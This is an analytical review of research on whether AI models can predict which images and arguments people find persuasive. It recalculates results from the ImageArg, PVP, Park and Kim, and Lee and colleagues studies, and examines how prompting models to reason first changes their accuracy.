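### From tweets to personal ratings

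*ImageArg* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt, collected 1,003 tweets about gun control, each with an image. Three people rated how persuasive each tweet's text was from 0 to 4, then rated it again with the image. The image's score was the average gain across the three raters, with any rater's loss counted as zero. Images that scored above 0.5 were labeled persuasive, so an image could qualify if one rater went up two points, even if the other two thought it made the tweet less persuasive. About a quarter of the images qualified.

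Classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and an image-recognition network predicted these labels poorly. Their F1 scores were between 24% and 38%, lower than the 41% from answering "persuasive" every time. A competition the next year added tweets about abortion, and the best of its 21 entries reached an F1 score of 55.6%, according to *Overview of ImageArg-2023* (Liu, Elaraby and colleagues, 2023). Always answering "persuasive" would have scored about 52%, because 106 of the 300 test images were persuasive.

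In 2025, Kim and colleagues built a much larger dataset, Personalized Visual Persuasion (PVP), which has 28,454 images for 596 messages, such as "Do not smoke" and "Do yoga every morning". The images follow nine persuasion strategies. An image can show how the viewer will feel, how other people will feel, how others will see the viewer, or some other consequence such as better health. Each has a positive version (what happens if you follow the advice) and a negative one (what happens if you don't). The ninth shows that many other people already follow the advice.

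GPT-4o wrote three reasons per strategy for each message. For each reason, the researchers took one image from the image generator DALL·E and one from a Google search, which gave 54 images per message. They discarded about six of these, mostly because the image did not convey its reason clearly or contained too much text.

Four people in South Korea rated each image. Each person rated images for only one message, answered questionnaires about their personality and values, and said whether they already followed the message's advice. There were 2,521 raters for 596 messages, or about four per message, so roughly the same four people rated all the images for a given message.

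This makes some of the dataset's patterns hard to interpret. Images for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19 out of 10, while those for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. Kim and colleagues suggest that people respond better to advice that is easy to follow. But each of those averages comes from about four people, and Lee and colleagues found that individual raters' averages ranged from 0.02 to 10, with 22% of raters averaging below 3. "Do squats" may have scored low only because its few raters tended to give low scores.

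Raters who already followed the advice also gave higher scores, averaging 5.0 compared with 4.3 for the rest. O'Keefe suspected the same pattern in ratings of anti-smoking advertisements.

### Predicting one viewer's rating

Kim and colleagues asked models to predict a particular rater's score from the image, the message and the rater's questionnaire results. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the real scores. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model that was given written descriptions of the images, the correlation was 0.07 before fine-tuning on PVP and 0.25 after.

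The models' root-mean-square errors ranged from 3.4 to 4.0 points. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, answering 5 every time would give an error of about 3.2, lower than any model's. The real scores form a bell curve with additional peaks at 0 and 10, so they are probably no more spread out than evenly distributed scores would be.

These low correlations look less bad given how little human raters agree with each other. Lee and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.151 between raters for the AI-generated half of PVP. One viewer's score is therefore a poor predictor of another's, and GPT-4o probably predicted a viewer's score about as well as another viewer would have.

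The evidence that knowing the viewer's values improves prediction is weak. Fine-tuning Llama with each rater's values raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.25 and reduced the error from 3.78 to 3.40. However, the training and test scores came from the same people, and ten value scores nearly identify a person. The model could have learned that people with a certain profile score everything highly, rather than how values change someone's response to an image. Kim and colleagues report that the model performed well on new messages, which also had new raters, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

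They also report surprisingly high correlations between traits and strategies, such as 0.95 between agreeableness and the scores for images of negative consequences. This figure presumably comes from group averages, because individual ratings this noisy could hardly correlate so strongly with anything.

### GPT-5 on 562 clear cases

Park and Kim built a test from cases where human raters agreed. They grouped scores into low (0–2), middle (3–7) and high (8–10), then kept only the pairs of image and message that all four raters scored low or all four scored high. This left 384 unpersuasive pairs and 178 persuasive ones. Four models from 2025 used direct prediction to answer yes or no on whether each pair was persuasive.

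Park and Kim posted the study in November 2025 and later revised it. The recall, precision and accuracy below come from the revised version, and the other two columns are calculated from these three.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Unpersuasive images judged correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.88% | 51.01% | 56.0% | 69.57% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.19% | 44.13% | 43.0% | 60.14% | 70.1% |
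| Gemma 3 27B | 88.76% | 46.33% | 52.3% | 63.88% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.89% | 40.51% | 38.8% | 54.98% | 64.3% |
| Always "unpersuasive" | 0% | none | 100% | 68.3% | 50% |

GPT-5 was about one percentage point more accurate than a program that labels every image unpersuasive, and the other three models were less accurate than that program. Park and Kim call the models' performance poor. On balanced accuracy, all four models were clearly better than chance, and GPT-5 looks fairly good. Its Cohen's kappa works out to 0.44, which is conventionally called "moderate" agreement.

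GPT-5 correctly labeled 176 of the 178 persuasive images, but it also labeled 169 of the 384 unpersuasive ones as persuasive. If a campaign ran every image GPT-5 approved, almost half of them would be unpersuasive. But GPT-5 was right for 215 of the 217 images it labeled unpersuasive, so the campaign could safely use it to throw out bad drafts.

If half of the images had been persuasive and GPT-5 had made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would have been 69% instead of 51%.

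A survey of new raters gives a rough human comparison. Park and Kim recruited 476 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 141 who passed their quality checks. Those answers matched the original labels about 78% of the time, eight points above GPT-5's accuracy. The new raters answered in a different setting from the Korean raters, and their balanced accuracy can't be calculated without separate figures for persuasive and unpersuasive images. Still, their disagreement with the labels suggests that these images are less clear-cut than the unanimous ratings imply.

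The scores may also understate what the models could do, because Park and Kim ran GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to "minimal" and ran the open models in a compressed form to save computing power.

### Why models say "persuasive" so often

Models other than these four also over-predict persuasiveness. Lee and colleagues tested four smaller open models on a different selection from PVP, about half of it persuasive, and found recall between 81% and 99.8% and precision between 50% and 61%. LLaVA-1.6 7B was the most extreme, labeling nearly everything persuasive, and had a balanced accuracy of 50.6%.

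Qwen2.5-VL 7B had similar balanced accuracy in both studies, 64.3% in one and 63.2% in the other. Most of the gap in its precision, 40.5% versus 59.6%, therefore comes from the different shares of persuasive images in the two tests.

Larger models are not reliably better. When Park and Kim compared three sizes of Gemma 3, the middle one (12 billion parameters) had a balanced accuracy of about 72%, slightly higher than the 27-billion version. Every additional model they tested, including one trained to reason at length, had much higher recall than precision.

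This is the opposite of the bias that models showed as outside observers on ChangeMyView. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference. PVP's raters said how strongly an image motivated them to act, whereas Lee and colleagues asked their models, "Does this image persuasively convey the message?" A well-composed picture of someone doing squats could easily convey "Do squats" without motivating the viewer to do any. The rater would then answer "no" and the model "yes", and both answers would be reasonable because the questions differ.

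The way Kim and colleagues built the dataset probably adds to the problem. They generated or searched for each image to support its message, then filtered out many that did not get their reason across. Most of the remaining images make some case for their message, and the prompts don't specify how good that case must be for people to rate an image highly.

Warnings in the prompt can make models a little stricter about all images, but only slightly better at telling persuasive images from unpersuasive ones. Park and Kim told the four models not to assume that including people makes an image more persuasive. On average, the share of unpersuasive images that the models approved fell by 9.4 percentage points, but the share of persuasive images they approved also fell by 4.4 points, so balanced accuracy rose by only about 2.5 points. A prompt that listed all nine visual factors in the study at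 once had almost no effect.

### What the raters responded to

To find out which features matter to people and which to models, Park and Kim measured three groups of "visual persuasive factors".

**Perceptual factors** cover brightness, how vivid and varied the colours are, and whether the main colour suits the message. The main colour counts as suitable if it is one of three colours GPT-5 said it would expect after reading the message and the reason behind the image. Park and Kim also checked whether images with a positive strategy were bright and those with a negative strategy were dark.

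**Compositional factors** describe layout. Park and Kim used one program to predict where viewers would look and another to outline the parts of the image related to the message. They then measured how much of the predicted gaze and the outlined areas fell near the centre, and how much fell near the four points where lines dividing the picture into thirds cross, a common guide for photographers.

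**Semantic factors** are whether the image shows a person, readable text, or an object named in the message, such as the knife in "Be careful when using a knife".

Many of these factors differed between the images people found persuasive and those they didn't, but most of the differences were small. The main colour matched an expected one in 53% of persuasive images and 38% of unpersuasive ones. Persuasive images had more varied but slightly less vivid colours, and those with a negative strategy tended to be darker. Predicted attention fell near the rule-of-thirds points a little more often in persuasive images (20.6% against 17.5%). In the first version of the paper, Park and Kim described colour and layout as only weak guides, and the revised figures are consistent with that.

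Of the three semantic factors, objects named in the message were the strongest predictor of a "persuasive" verdict. The table gives the odds ratio for each factor, and asterisks again mark figures that are not statistically significant.

| Verdicts by | Object from the message | Person | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.36 | 1.25* | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 2.87 | 1.56 | 0.94* |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.68 | 1.58 | 1.35* |
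| Gemma 3 27B | 2.03 | 1.88 | 1.37* |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.73 | 2.48 | 1.47* |

Park and Kim then compared the unpersuasive images that each model wrongly judged persuasive with those it correctly rejected. For three of the four models, the odds of showing an object from the message were about twice as high for the misjudged images. The misjudged images also showed people more often for three models and contained text more often for two. Park and Kim conclude that models treat these features as sufficient evidence of persuasiveness.

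That conclusion doesn't follow for objects, because any useful clue will be more common among a judge's false alarms, even if the judge gives it the right weight. If a doctor treats fever as a sign of flu, most of the patients they wrongly diagnose with flu will have a fever. Models rely on objects too much only if their verdicts depend on objects more than the raters' verdicts do, and the table shows that they depend on them less.

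The evidence is stronger for people and text. All four models favoured images with people more than the raters did. The raters disliked text, while the models were neutral or slightly favoured it. However, only 124 of the 562 images contain text, and we can't tell from the figures whether the text itself put the raters off or just tends to appear in worse images.

Park and Kim's survey of new raters doesn't show which features people care about. Respondents rated how much each factor had influenced them, and all nine factors, even text, scored higher for persuasive images than for unpersuasive ones. People who like an image may say that everything in it influenced them.

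The factors contain information that the models' verdicts lack. Park and Kim trained logistic regressions to predict the human labels, some from a model's verdict alone and others from the verdict and the factors, and compared them using **AUC** (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen persuasive image higher than a randomly chosen unpersuasive one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

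| Model | AUC, verdict alone | AUC, verdict plus factors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.8% | 85.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.5% | 79.6% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.5% | 75.4% | 10.9 |

The factors alone scored 71.8%, about as well as GPT-5-mini or Gemma 3, which is impressive for a list of simple measurements.

Part of the gain arises because GPT-5 answered only yes or no. With just two possible scores, it ties on about 44% of the pairs used to compute AUC, and almost any relevant extra information will break some of those ties in the right direction. Having GPT-5 give a score from 0 to 10 might have closed some of the gap. The regressions also had an advantage over the models, because measures such as the colour match use the reason behind each image, which the models were not given.

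### The message-relevance shortcut

Lee and colleagues examined the models' rationales to find out why they predict too often that an image is persuasive. In their main example, the message is "Make coffee at home" and the image shows a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. The model answers that the image is persuasive because the machine suggests that making coffee is easy. Most raters were not persuaded. The researchers note that the image also contains long receipts and luxurious styling, which make home coffee look expensive.

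One proposed explanation for why models misjudge persuasive images is the **message-relevance shortcut**, in which a model finds something related to the message and treats its presence as enough. On this account, the model can see what is in the image but uses the evidence badly, because it collects points in the image's favour and ignores distractions or signs that the image is too dull to make anyone act.

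GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, read the rationale behind each "persuasive" verdict to measure how common the shortcut is. A rationale counted as a shortcut if it relied mainly on something related to the message and never explained how this would affect a viewer. GPT-6 Astra agreed with human judges in 90% of cases.

| Model | Shortcuts among all "persuasive" verdicts | Shortcuts among wrong "persuasive" verdicts |
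|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 13.9% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The shortcut describes Phi's rationales well, but it accounts for few of the other models' mistakes. If it were a major cause of error, it should be clearly more common in wrong verdicts than in "persuasive" verdicts overall, but only Phi shows much of a difference. Gemma also predicted "persuasive" too often, even though it almost never wrote a rationale that used the shortcut.

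A model could still take the shortcut without stating it in its rationale. Over-prediction also occurs in direct prediction, where there is no rationale to inspect, and a model that has already predicted "persuasive" can easily add a sentence about the viewer's emotions. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models on written rationales to try to reduce the shortcut, it became rarer in every model except Gemma.

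### What the filters remove

Both studies discarded most of PVP. Park and Kim kept 562 of 28,454 images (2%). Their filter removed 2,227 images that all four raters agreed were middling. Lee and colleagues started from the 14,161 AI-generated images, partly because many of the web images did not fit their messages, and kept about 1,029 (7%).

Filtering was reasonable because the raters barely agreed. Over the whole dataset, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.02 for the original scores and 0.06 for the three bands. But with agreement that low, the raters were probably unanimous on some images by luck. If they had ignored the images and each given a low score 30% of the time, all four would still have agreed on "low" for 0.8% of images, or about 230 in a dataset of this size, compared with the 384 that Park and Kim found. New raters matched Park and Kim's labels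 78% of the time, so luck can't explain most of them.

A more specific problem is that the same few people rated all the images for a given message. If the four people assigned to "Do squats" hate exercise, they may give every image a low score, and all of those images can enter the test as "unpersuasive" however good they are. A model that sees only the image and the message has no information about the raters. It could also raise its score just by recognising unpopular advice, much as a model can predict experiments well by telling easy topics from hard ones. Testing GPT-5 on the messages alone would show how much of its 77% balanced accuracy depends on the images.

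Lee and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing each score with the rater's other scores. They counted a score in the rater's top quarter as a vote for "persuasive" and one in the bottom quarter as a vote for "unpersuasive", and ignored the rest. They kept an image if at least 75% of its votes agreed. Because each rater saw only one message, "persuasive" here means roughly "one of the better images for this message". A campaign choosing among several draft posters for one message makes a similar judgment.

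Their filter is looser, however. It keeps an image if at least three of four raters vote the same way, which would happen 62.5% of the time if they voted at random with equal odds. Filtering raised agreement among the votes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.29 to 0.50, but random votes put through the same filter would reach about 0.2.

Park and Kim also tested the models on broader selections of images, labelling each image by the majority of its raters. They emphasise that over-prediction persisted. Converting their results to balanced accuracy shows that GPT-5 also became worse at distinguishing persuasive images from unpersuasive ones.

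| Pairs in the test | GPT-5's accuracy | Always "unpersuasive" | GPT-5's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 562 (all raters agree) | 69.6% | 68.3% | 77.4% |
| 834 | 67.5% | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| 4,531 | 60.7% | 66.2% | 68.8% |

Some of this decline is inevitable, because labels are less reliable when raters disagree. Even the largest selection covers only 16% of PVP, so GPT-5 would presumably do worse still on a typical image.

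The filters also remove most of what PVP was built to study. Park and Kim tested whether 20 personality traits and values changed the influence of their visual factors, and only one of 220 combinations was significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is weak evidence that personality doesn't matter, because they had already discarded the images on which viewers with different personalities disagreed.

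A single label can hide disagreement between viewers. The coffee image's four ratings were 3, 4, 5 and 9, so Lee and colleagues labeled it unpersuasive in their test. A model that predicts it is persuasive is marked wrong, even though the viewer who gave it a 9 found it persuasive.

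## Asking a model to reason before it answers

Asking models to reason before they answer has not made them reliably better at predicting persuasion. In tests published between 2024 and 2026, it helped some models and hurt others, while the performance of GPT-5, the strongest model tested, barely changed. Most of the evidence is about images. For text, Rescala and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning, but on a task in which the model never sees an argument.

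### The case for and the case against

The case for reasoning has four premises:

1. Whether a message persuades depends on several cues, which can pull in different directions. A photograph of a wrecked car may frighten drivers into slowing down, or it may be so gory that they look away.
2. A model that answers at once may rely on the most obvious cue, such as the car.
3. If the model first writes the cues down, they become part of the text that its answer follows from, so the less obvious ones can affect the verdict too.
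4. The model gives each cue roughly the weight that people give it.

There is decent evidence that several cues matter and that direct answers miss some of them. Park and Kim predicted the human labels better from a model's verdict plus their visual factors than from the verdict alone. The premise about weights has much weaker support. On ChangeMyView, GPT-5.4 mini's ratings of 29 features predicted deltas better than its own verdicts did, but only after a regression trained on real deltas set the weights. Listing more cues does not by itself give a model those weights.

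The case against starts with the audience:

1. People's reactions to a message are partly unreflective. The Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route people think about the content of the message, and on the peripheral route they respond to immediate cues.
2. Written reasons suit the central route better. It is easy to explain why a coffee machine supports "Make coffee at home" and hard to explain why a picture feels dull.
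3. A model that already leans towards an answer can produce reasons for it, and those reasons then make the answer even more likely.

A model can reason about reactions that are themselves unreflective, as advertisers do when they think about impulse purchases. For example, it could write that most viewers would find the picture dull and look away. The objection that people react without reflecting applies only if the model assesses the merits of the message instead of the likely reaction to it.

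One-sided reasons are a more serious worry, and Lee and colleagues see the message-relevance shortcut as an example. If they are right, reasoning should make a model approve more images of every kind, whereas if reasoning improves prediction, the model should approve more of the persuasive images and fewer of the unpersuasive ones.

### Text: guessing where a stranger stands

Rescala and colleagues tested reasoning only on the task of predicting which side a voter supported before a debate. Half the runs included the voter's positions on the 48 "big issues". To test reasoning, they prompted the model to give a step-by-step evaluation and then an answer.

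| Model | Traits, direct | Traits, reasoning | Traits and issues, direct | Traits and issues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 41.30% | 40.05% | 38.92% | 37.38% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.67% | 41.83% | 40.60% | 40.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.94% | 39.45% | 41.80% | 37.80% |
| GPT-4 | 42.70% | 43.30% | 42.46% | 45.03% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, and Rescala and colleagues conclude that the prompt made no real difference. GPT-3.5's losses of 3.5 and 4.0 points are the largest changes and go in the same direction, so they may be real. GPT-4 gained 0.6 points when it had only the traits and 2.6 points when it also had the 48 positions. The larger gain could easily be luck, though the pattern is consistent with reasoning helping a capable model sort through a lot of information.

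The prompt told the model to evaluate "the data given in the proposition", but the useful data were in the description of the voter.

Asking for reasons can also reduce the number of usable answers. Llama 2's score of 37.38% lies above its own confidence interval, as Mistral's did on the after-debate task. If unusable replies are again the cause, about one in seven of Llama 2's replies was unusable.

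Rescala and colleagues also read some of the reasons and noticed that the four models made similar assumptions about the voters. Yet the models' answers agreed only slightly better than chance. Either the reasons had little influence on the answers, or the same assumptions can lead to "Pro" in one model and "Con" in another. In both cases, a reader could not tell from the reasons which answer to trust.

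None of this shows whether reasoning helps a model judge an argument. In the ChangeMyView studies, Chen and colleagues had their models give a verdict before justifying it, while Freeborn and colleagues had theirs reason step by step. Comparing their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two teams also used different models, tasks and scores. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, matched people's rankings of debate speeches less closely than some older models did, but it differs from them in many ways besides its reasoning.

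The most encouraging result for text comes from Li and Ji's climate experiment, where a prompt that led the model from values to beliefs to behaviour usually made its predictions of average treatment effects more accurate. The prompt gave the model a theory of how people respond to messages as well as an instruction to reason, and most of the improvement may have come from the theory.

### Images: one instruction, opposite effects

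Park and Kim tried several prompts on their 562 clear cases:

- **Step by step.** The prompt adds "Let's think step by step".
- **Guided chain.** The model lists the objects that might matter, assesses how well the image fits the message and then decides.
- **Objects named.** The model answers directly, but the prompt lists the objects from the message that software has found in the image. Images without such an object get no list.
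- **Step by step, objects named.** The model gets both the list and the instruction to think step by step.

The table gives balanced accuracy, worked out from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Guided chain | Objects named | Step by step, objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 76.8% | 74.3% | 75.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.1% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
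| Gemma 3 27B | 70.6% | 62.7% | 54.9% | 68.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.3% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 63.4% | 69.2% |

Thinking step by step lowered Gemma's score by about eight points and raised Qwen's by about six. GPT-5-mini's score rose by almost three points and GPT-5's fell by less than one, but with this many images, changes of up to about three points could be chance. The average change across the four models was almost exactly zero.

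The results look different on plain accuracy, where Qwen rose from 55.0% to 68.1%. Much of that gain came from answering "persuasive" less often, which raises accuracy on a test where about two thirds of the images are unpersuasive. Always answering "unpersuasive" would still have been slightly more accurate than Qwen.

The guided chain did worst with Gemma, which labeled 338 of the 384 unpersuasive images persuasive. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason. In the last step, the model judges whether the image "effectively expresses or reinforces the message", which an image can do without motivating anyone. The prompt describes objects as only supporting cues, but it also states that a missing object need not make an image less persuasive, which gives the model another reason to call an image persuasive.

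Park and Kim ran the two OpenAI models at the "minimal" reasoning setting for the direct and step-by-step prompts, but at "medium" for the guided chain. Both models reason by default, but the "minimal" setting keeps the baseline fairly close to direct prediction. With the guided chain, GPT-5 scored three points lower and GPT-5-mini almost three points higher, but we can't tell how much of either change came from the prompt and how much from the extra reasoning.

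Naming the objects lowered every model's score, with or without reasoning. Scores fell by one to two points when the models answered directly. Adding the list to step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by almost five points and GPT-5-mini's by six, while Gemma's and Qwen's fell less. A list of relevant objects seems to give a model material for arguing in the image's favour, which it can use when it reasons. This is the study's best evidence for the worry about one-sided reasons.

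Park and Kim also compared two versions of Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model from 2025. One is a standard instruction-following version, and the other reasons at length by default. Balanced accuracy was about 73% for the standard version and 71% for the reasoning version. The reasoning version correctly identified more of the persuasive images (97% against 87%), but it also misclassified more of the unpersuasive ones as persuasive (55% against 41%). The two versions were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, but it gives no evidence that a model built to reason predicts persuasiveness better.

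### Telling the model not to trust a cue too much

Park and Kim got somewhat better results from prompts that didn't ask for reasoning, such as their warning about images with people. In each of these prompts, they described one visual factor and told the model to treat it as supporting evidence that depends on context. For example, they told the model to use colour only when it "plausibly affects persuasion for this message". The table shows how each prompt changed balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

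| Factor in the prompt | Average of four models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention near the rule-of-thirds points | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| People | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| Brightness | +2.2 | −1.4 |
| Text | +1.9 | −2.8 |
| Message-related area near the centre | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| Message-related area near the rule-of-thirds points | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Attention near the centre | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Colour | +1.4 | −2.9 |
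| Objects named in the message | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| All nine factors | +0.4 | −0.5 |

Park and Kim conclude that knowledge of these factors helps when the prompt frames them as context-dependent cues. The gains are small, though, and most come from Gemma and Qwen. Only three of the nine single-factor prompts helped GPT-5.

The pattern also suggests that the gains don't come from the knowledge in the prompts. The prompt with the largest average gain is about where viewers' attention falls relative to the rule-of-thirds points. It tells the model that it "may be provided with a saliency cue", meaning information about where people look first, but the published template has no place for such a cue, so the models apparently improved without it. The prompt about objects named in the message, the factor most strongly linked to the human ratings, produced the smallest gain of the nine.

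A simpler explanation is that any cautious sentence makes a model slightly less likely to answer "persuasive". The attention prompt describes its cue as weak and "not a decisive rule", and a model could easily apply that caution to the whole image. Greater caution can't fully explain the results, since it would lower approvals of good and bad images alike without necessarily improving balanced accuracy. A control prompt that asked for caution but named no factor would show how much the factors add. It would also account for the change in the model's role from an expert in persuasion to a plain evaluator.

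### Four small models

Lee and colleagues asked for the reasoning in a separate turn. In the direct version, the model answered yes or no to "Does this image persuasively convey the message?" In the reasoning version, the model first had to "consider" the same question in writing, then answered yes or no to a second prompt based on the image, the message and its reasoning. They repeated the test on five different splits of their data, each with about 206 test images. The table shows the average balanced accuracy and its standard deviation across the splits.

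| Model | Direct | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.2% ± 1.3 | 61.9% ± 1.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2% ± 1.4 | 56.9% ± 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7% ± 2.0 | 55.2% ± 1.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 50.6% ± 0.5 | 52.0% ± 2.4 |

Phi lost more than eight points and Gemma more than six when asked to reason first, and these drops are too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Qwen's loss and LLaVA's gain are small enough to be noise, and LLaVA scored close to chance with or without reasoning.

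All of these images came from an image generator. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen and Phi on photographs and other pictures from Google searches. On these web images, reasoning barely changed Qwen's balanced accuracy (74.0% to 74.6%) and lowered Phi's by two points (76.2% to 74.2%). On an even mix of generated and web images, reasoning made both models worse.

Both models already scored much higher on web images without reasoning, perhaps because some of those images have little to do with their messages, and a model can reject an irrelevant image without understanding persuasion. If so, reasoning did little harm when the task was mostly to check relevance, and more harm when nearly every image was relevant and the model had to judge its effect on people. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it rests on results from only two models.

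Models already fine-tuned on the correct labels, without any written reasons, lost between 5.5 and 9.4 points when a prompt asked them to reason first. Qwen, for example, fell from 74.6% to 69.1% and again called most images persuasive (68%, when about half were).

Some of LLaVA's loss of about seven points must come from the change of prompt rather than from reasoning. The model answered without reasons in 86% of cases, despite the instruction to give them. For the loss to come only from the other 14%, its balanced accuracy on those images would have had to fall by around 50 points, to far below chance. Lee and colleagues had trained these models to answer one question in one format and then tested them with another.

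### How the errors change

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a model judged more images persuasive or just became less accurate. This table shows how the share of images each model judged persuasive changed when the model reasoned first. The results for Park and Kim's models are from the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | Persuasive images approved | Unpersuasive images approved |
|---|---|---|
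| GPT-5 (Park and Kim) | 99% → 95% | 44% → 41% |
| GPT-5-mini (Park and Kim) | 97% → 97% | 57% → 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Park and Kim) | 89% → 94% | 48% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (Park and Kim) | 90% → 76% | 61% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (Lee and colleagues) | 81% → 85% | 55% → 61% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (Lee and colleagues) | 81% → 77% | 51% → 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Lee and colleagues) | 90% → 80% | 66% → 69% |
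| LLaVA-1.6 7B (Lee and colleagues) | 100% → 94% | 99% → 90% |

If reasoning mostly produced arguments in the image's favour, approvals would rise in both columns. That happened in only two of the eight rows, for the larger Gemma and for Qwen in the study by Lee and colleagues. GPT-5-mini comes closest to the improvement expected from reasoning, since it rejected more of the bad images without rejecting more of the good ones. GPT-5, LLaVA and Qwen in Park and Kim's study rejected more of both.

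Phi and the smaller Gemma don't fit either argument. Reasoning made them worse at telling persuasive images from unpersuasive ones, because they approved fewer of the former and more of the latter. The message-relevance shortcut could explain part of this for Phi, whose rationales often relied on it, but it can't explain much for Gemma, whose rationales almost never did.

Another explanation may fit Gemma better. Small models make mistakes when they describe images, and a wrong description can lead to a wrong prediction. Direct prediction avoids this problem because the model doesn't write a description first. In an automated check by Lee and colleagues, the image supported only about 52% of Gemma's rationales. But LLaVA's rationales were nearly as inaccurate (58% were supported) and its score didn't fall, although it was already at chance and had little room to fall.

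Park and Kim think the models fail at a later step. The models can name the objects in an image and relate them to the message, they argue, but can't reliably judge from this whether the image would persuade anyone. The case for reasoning has a similar weak point, since it assumes the model knows how much each cue matters to people. Their explanation also fits the finding that listing the relevant objects made predictions worse.

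Qwen2.5-VL 7B is the hardest case to explain, because with reasoning it gained six points in Park and Kim's study but lost about one in Lee and colleagues' study. Both studies used images from PVP, but they selected them differently, and Park and Kim ran the model in a compressed form. Park and Kim's prompt also asked the model to predict how persuasive "certain individuals" would find the image, which directs it to other people's reactions, while the model could answer Lee and colleagues' question by assessing the image on its merits. This difference could explain the results if reasoning helps only when it is about the audience. But Gemma 3 27B lost eight points with the same question in Park and Kim's study, so the wording can't be the only factor.

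### What models lose when they judge with reasons

Developers often use language models to grade other models' replies, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Research on it offers another reason why writing out reasons can hurt. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, looked at the probabilities behind a judge's answer. A model scoring from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score, and the user normally sees only the most likely one.

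Suppose a model scores two arguments for persuasiveness. For both, the most likely score is 6, with a probability of 55%. The model assigns the remaining 45% to a score of 8 for argument A and a score of 4 for argument B.

| | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 6 | 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 8 = 6.9 |
| Argument B | 6 | 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.1 |

Both arguments have the same most likely score, but A has the higher average. If the model first writes a paragraph of reasons that ends by calling the argument "fairly convincing", it may then put nearly all of the probability on 6 for both arguments, which would remove the information that separated them.

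Wang and colleagues measured this using GPT-4o, from 2024, and three small open models as judges. The models compared pairs of chatbot replies from RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench (the 1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous). In one set-up, the model scored each reply separately, with or without writing a brief explanation first. A correct winner earned a full point and a tie earned half a point. These are the results on RewardBench.

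| Judge | Most likely score, with reasons | Most likely score, without | Average score, with reasons | Average score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Leaving out the reasons improved accuracy across the four judges by 6.5 points when using the average score and by 1.4 points when using only the most likely score. The probabilities became more concentrated after reasoning. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.103 without reasons and 0.039 with them.

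That spread can help identify the better reply when the most likely scores tie. When the models scored replies without reasoning first, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. Choosing the reply with the higher average score was right in about 70% of those ties.

GPT-4o lost little from reasoning, so the problem may shrink as models improve. The question format also matters, because reasoning helped the three small models when they had to choose between two replies instead of scoring them. On RewardBench, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% and Prometheus's from 48.8% to 69.7%. But 48.8% is about what guessing would give, so Prometheus may not have coped with the format at all without reasoning. GPT-4o did slightly better without reasoning on RewardBench and slightly worse on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing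 two texts at once is hard for a small model, so working through the comparison helps it more than it hurts. If this carries over to persuasion, reasoning would be more useful for picking the better of two ChangeMyView replies than for rating one image.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps where someone can check each step and hurts where the question is a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same concentration of probability improved answers to numerical problems, which makes sense because settling on one answer helps when only one is right. But in their own tests on RewardBench's "Reasoning" category, where written reasons ought to help most on this explanation, Llama's average scores were right 81.9% of the time without reasons and 70.2% with them. When Llama had to choose between two replies in the same category, it was right 64.6% of the time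 without reasons and 78.3% with them.

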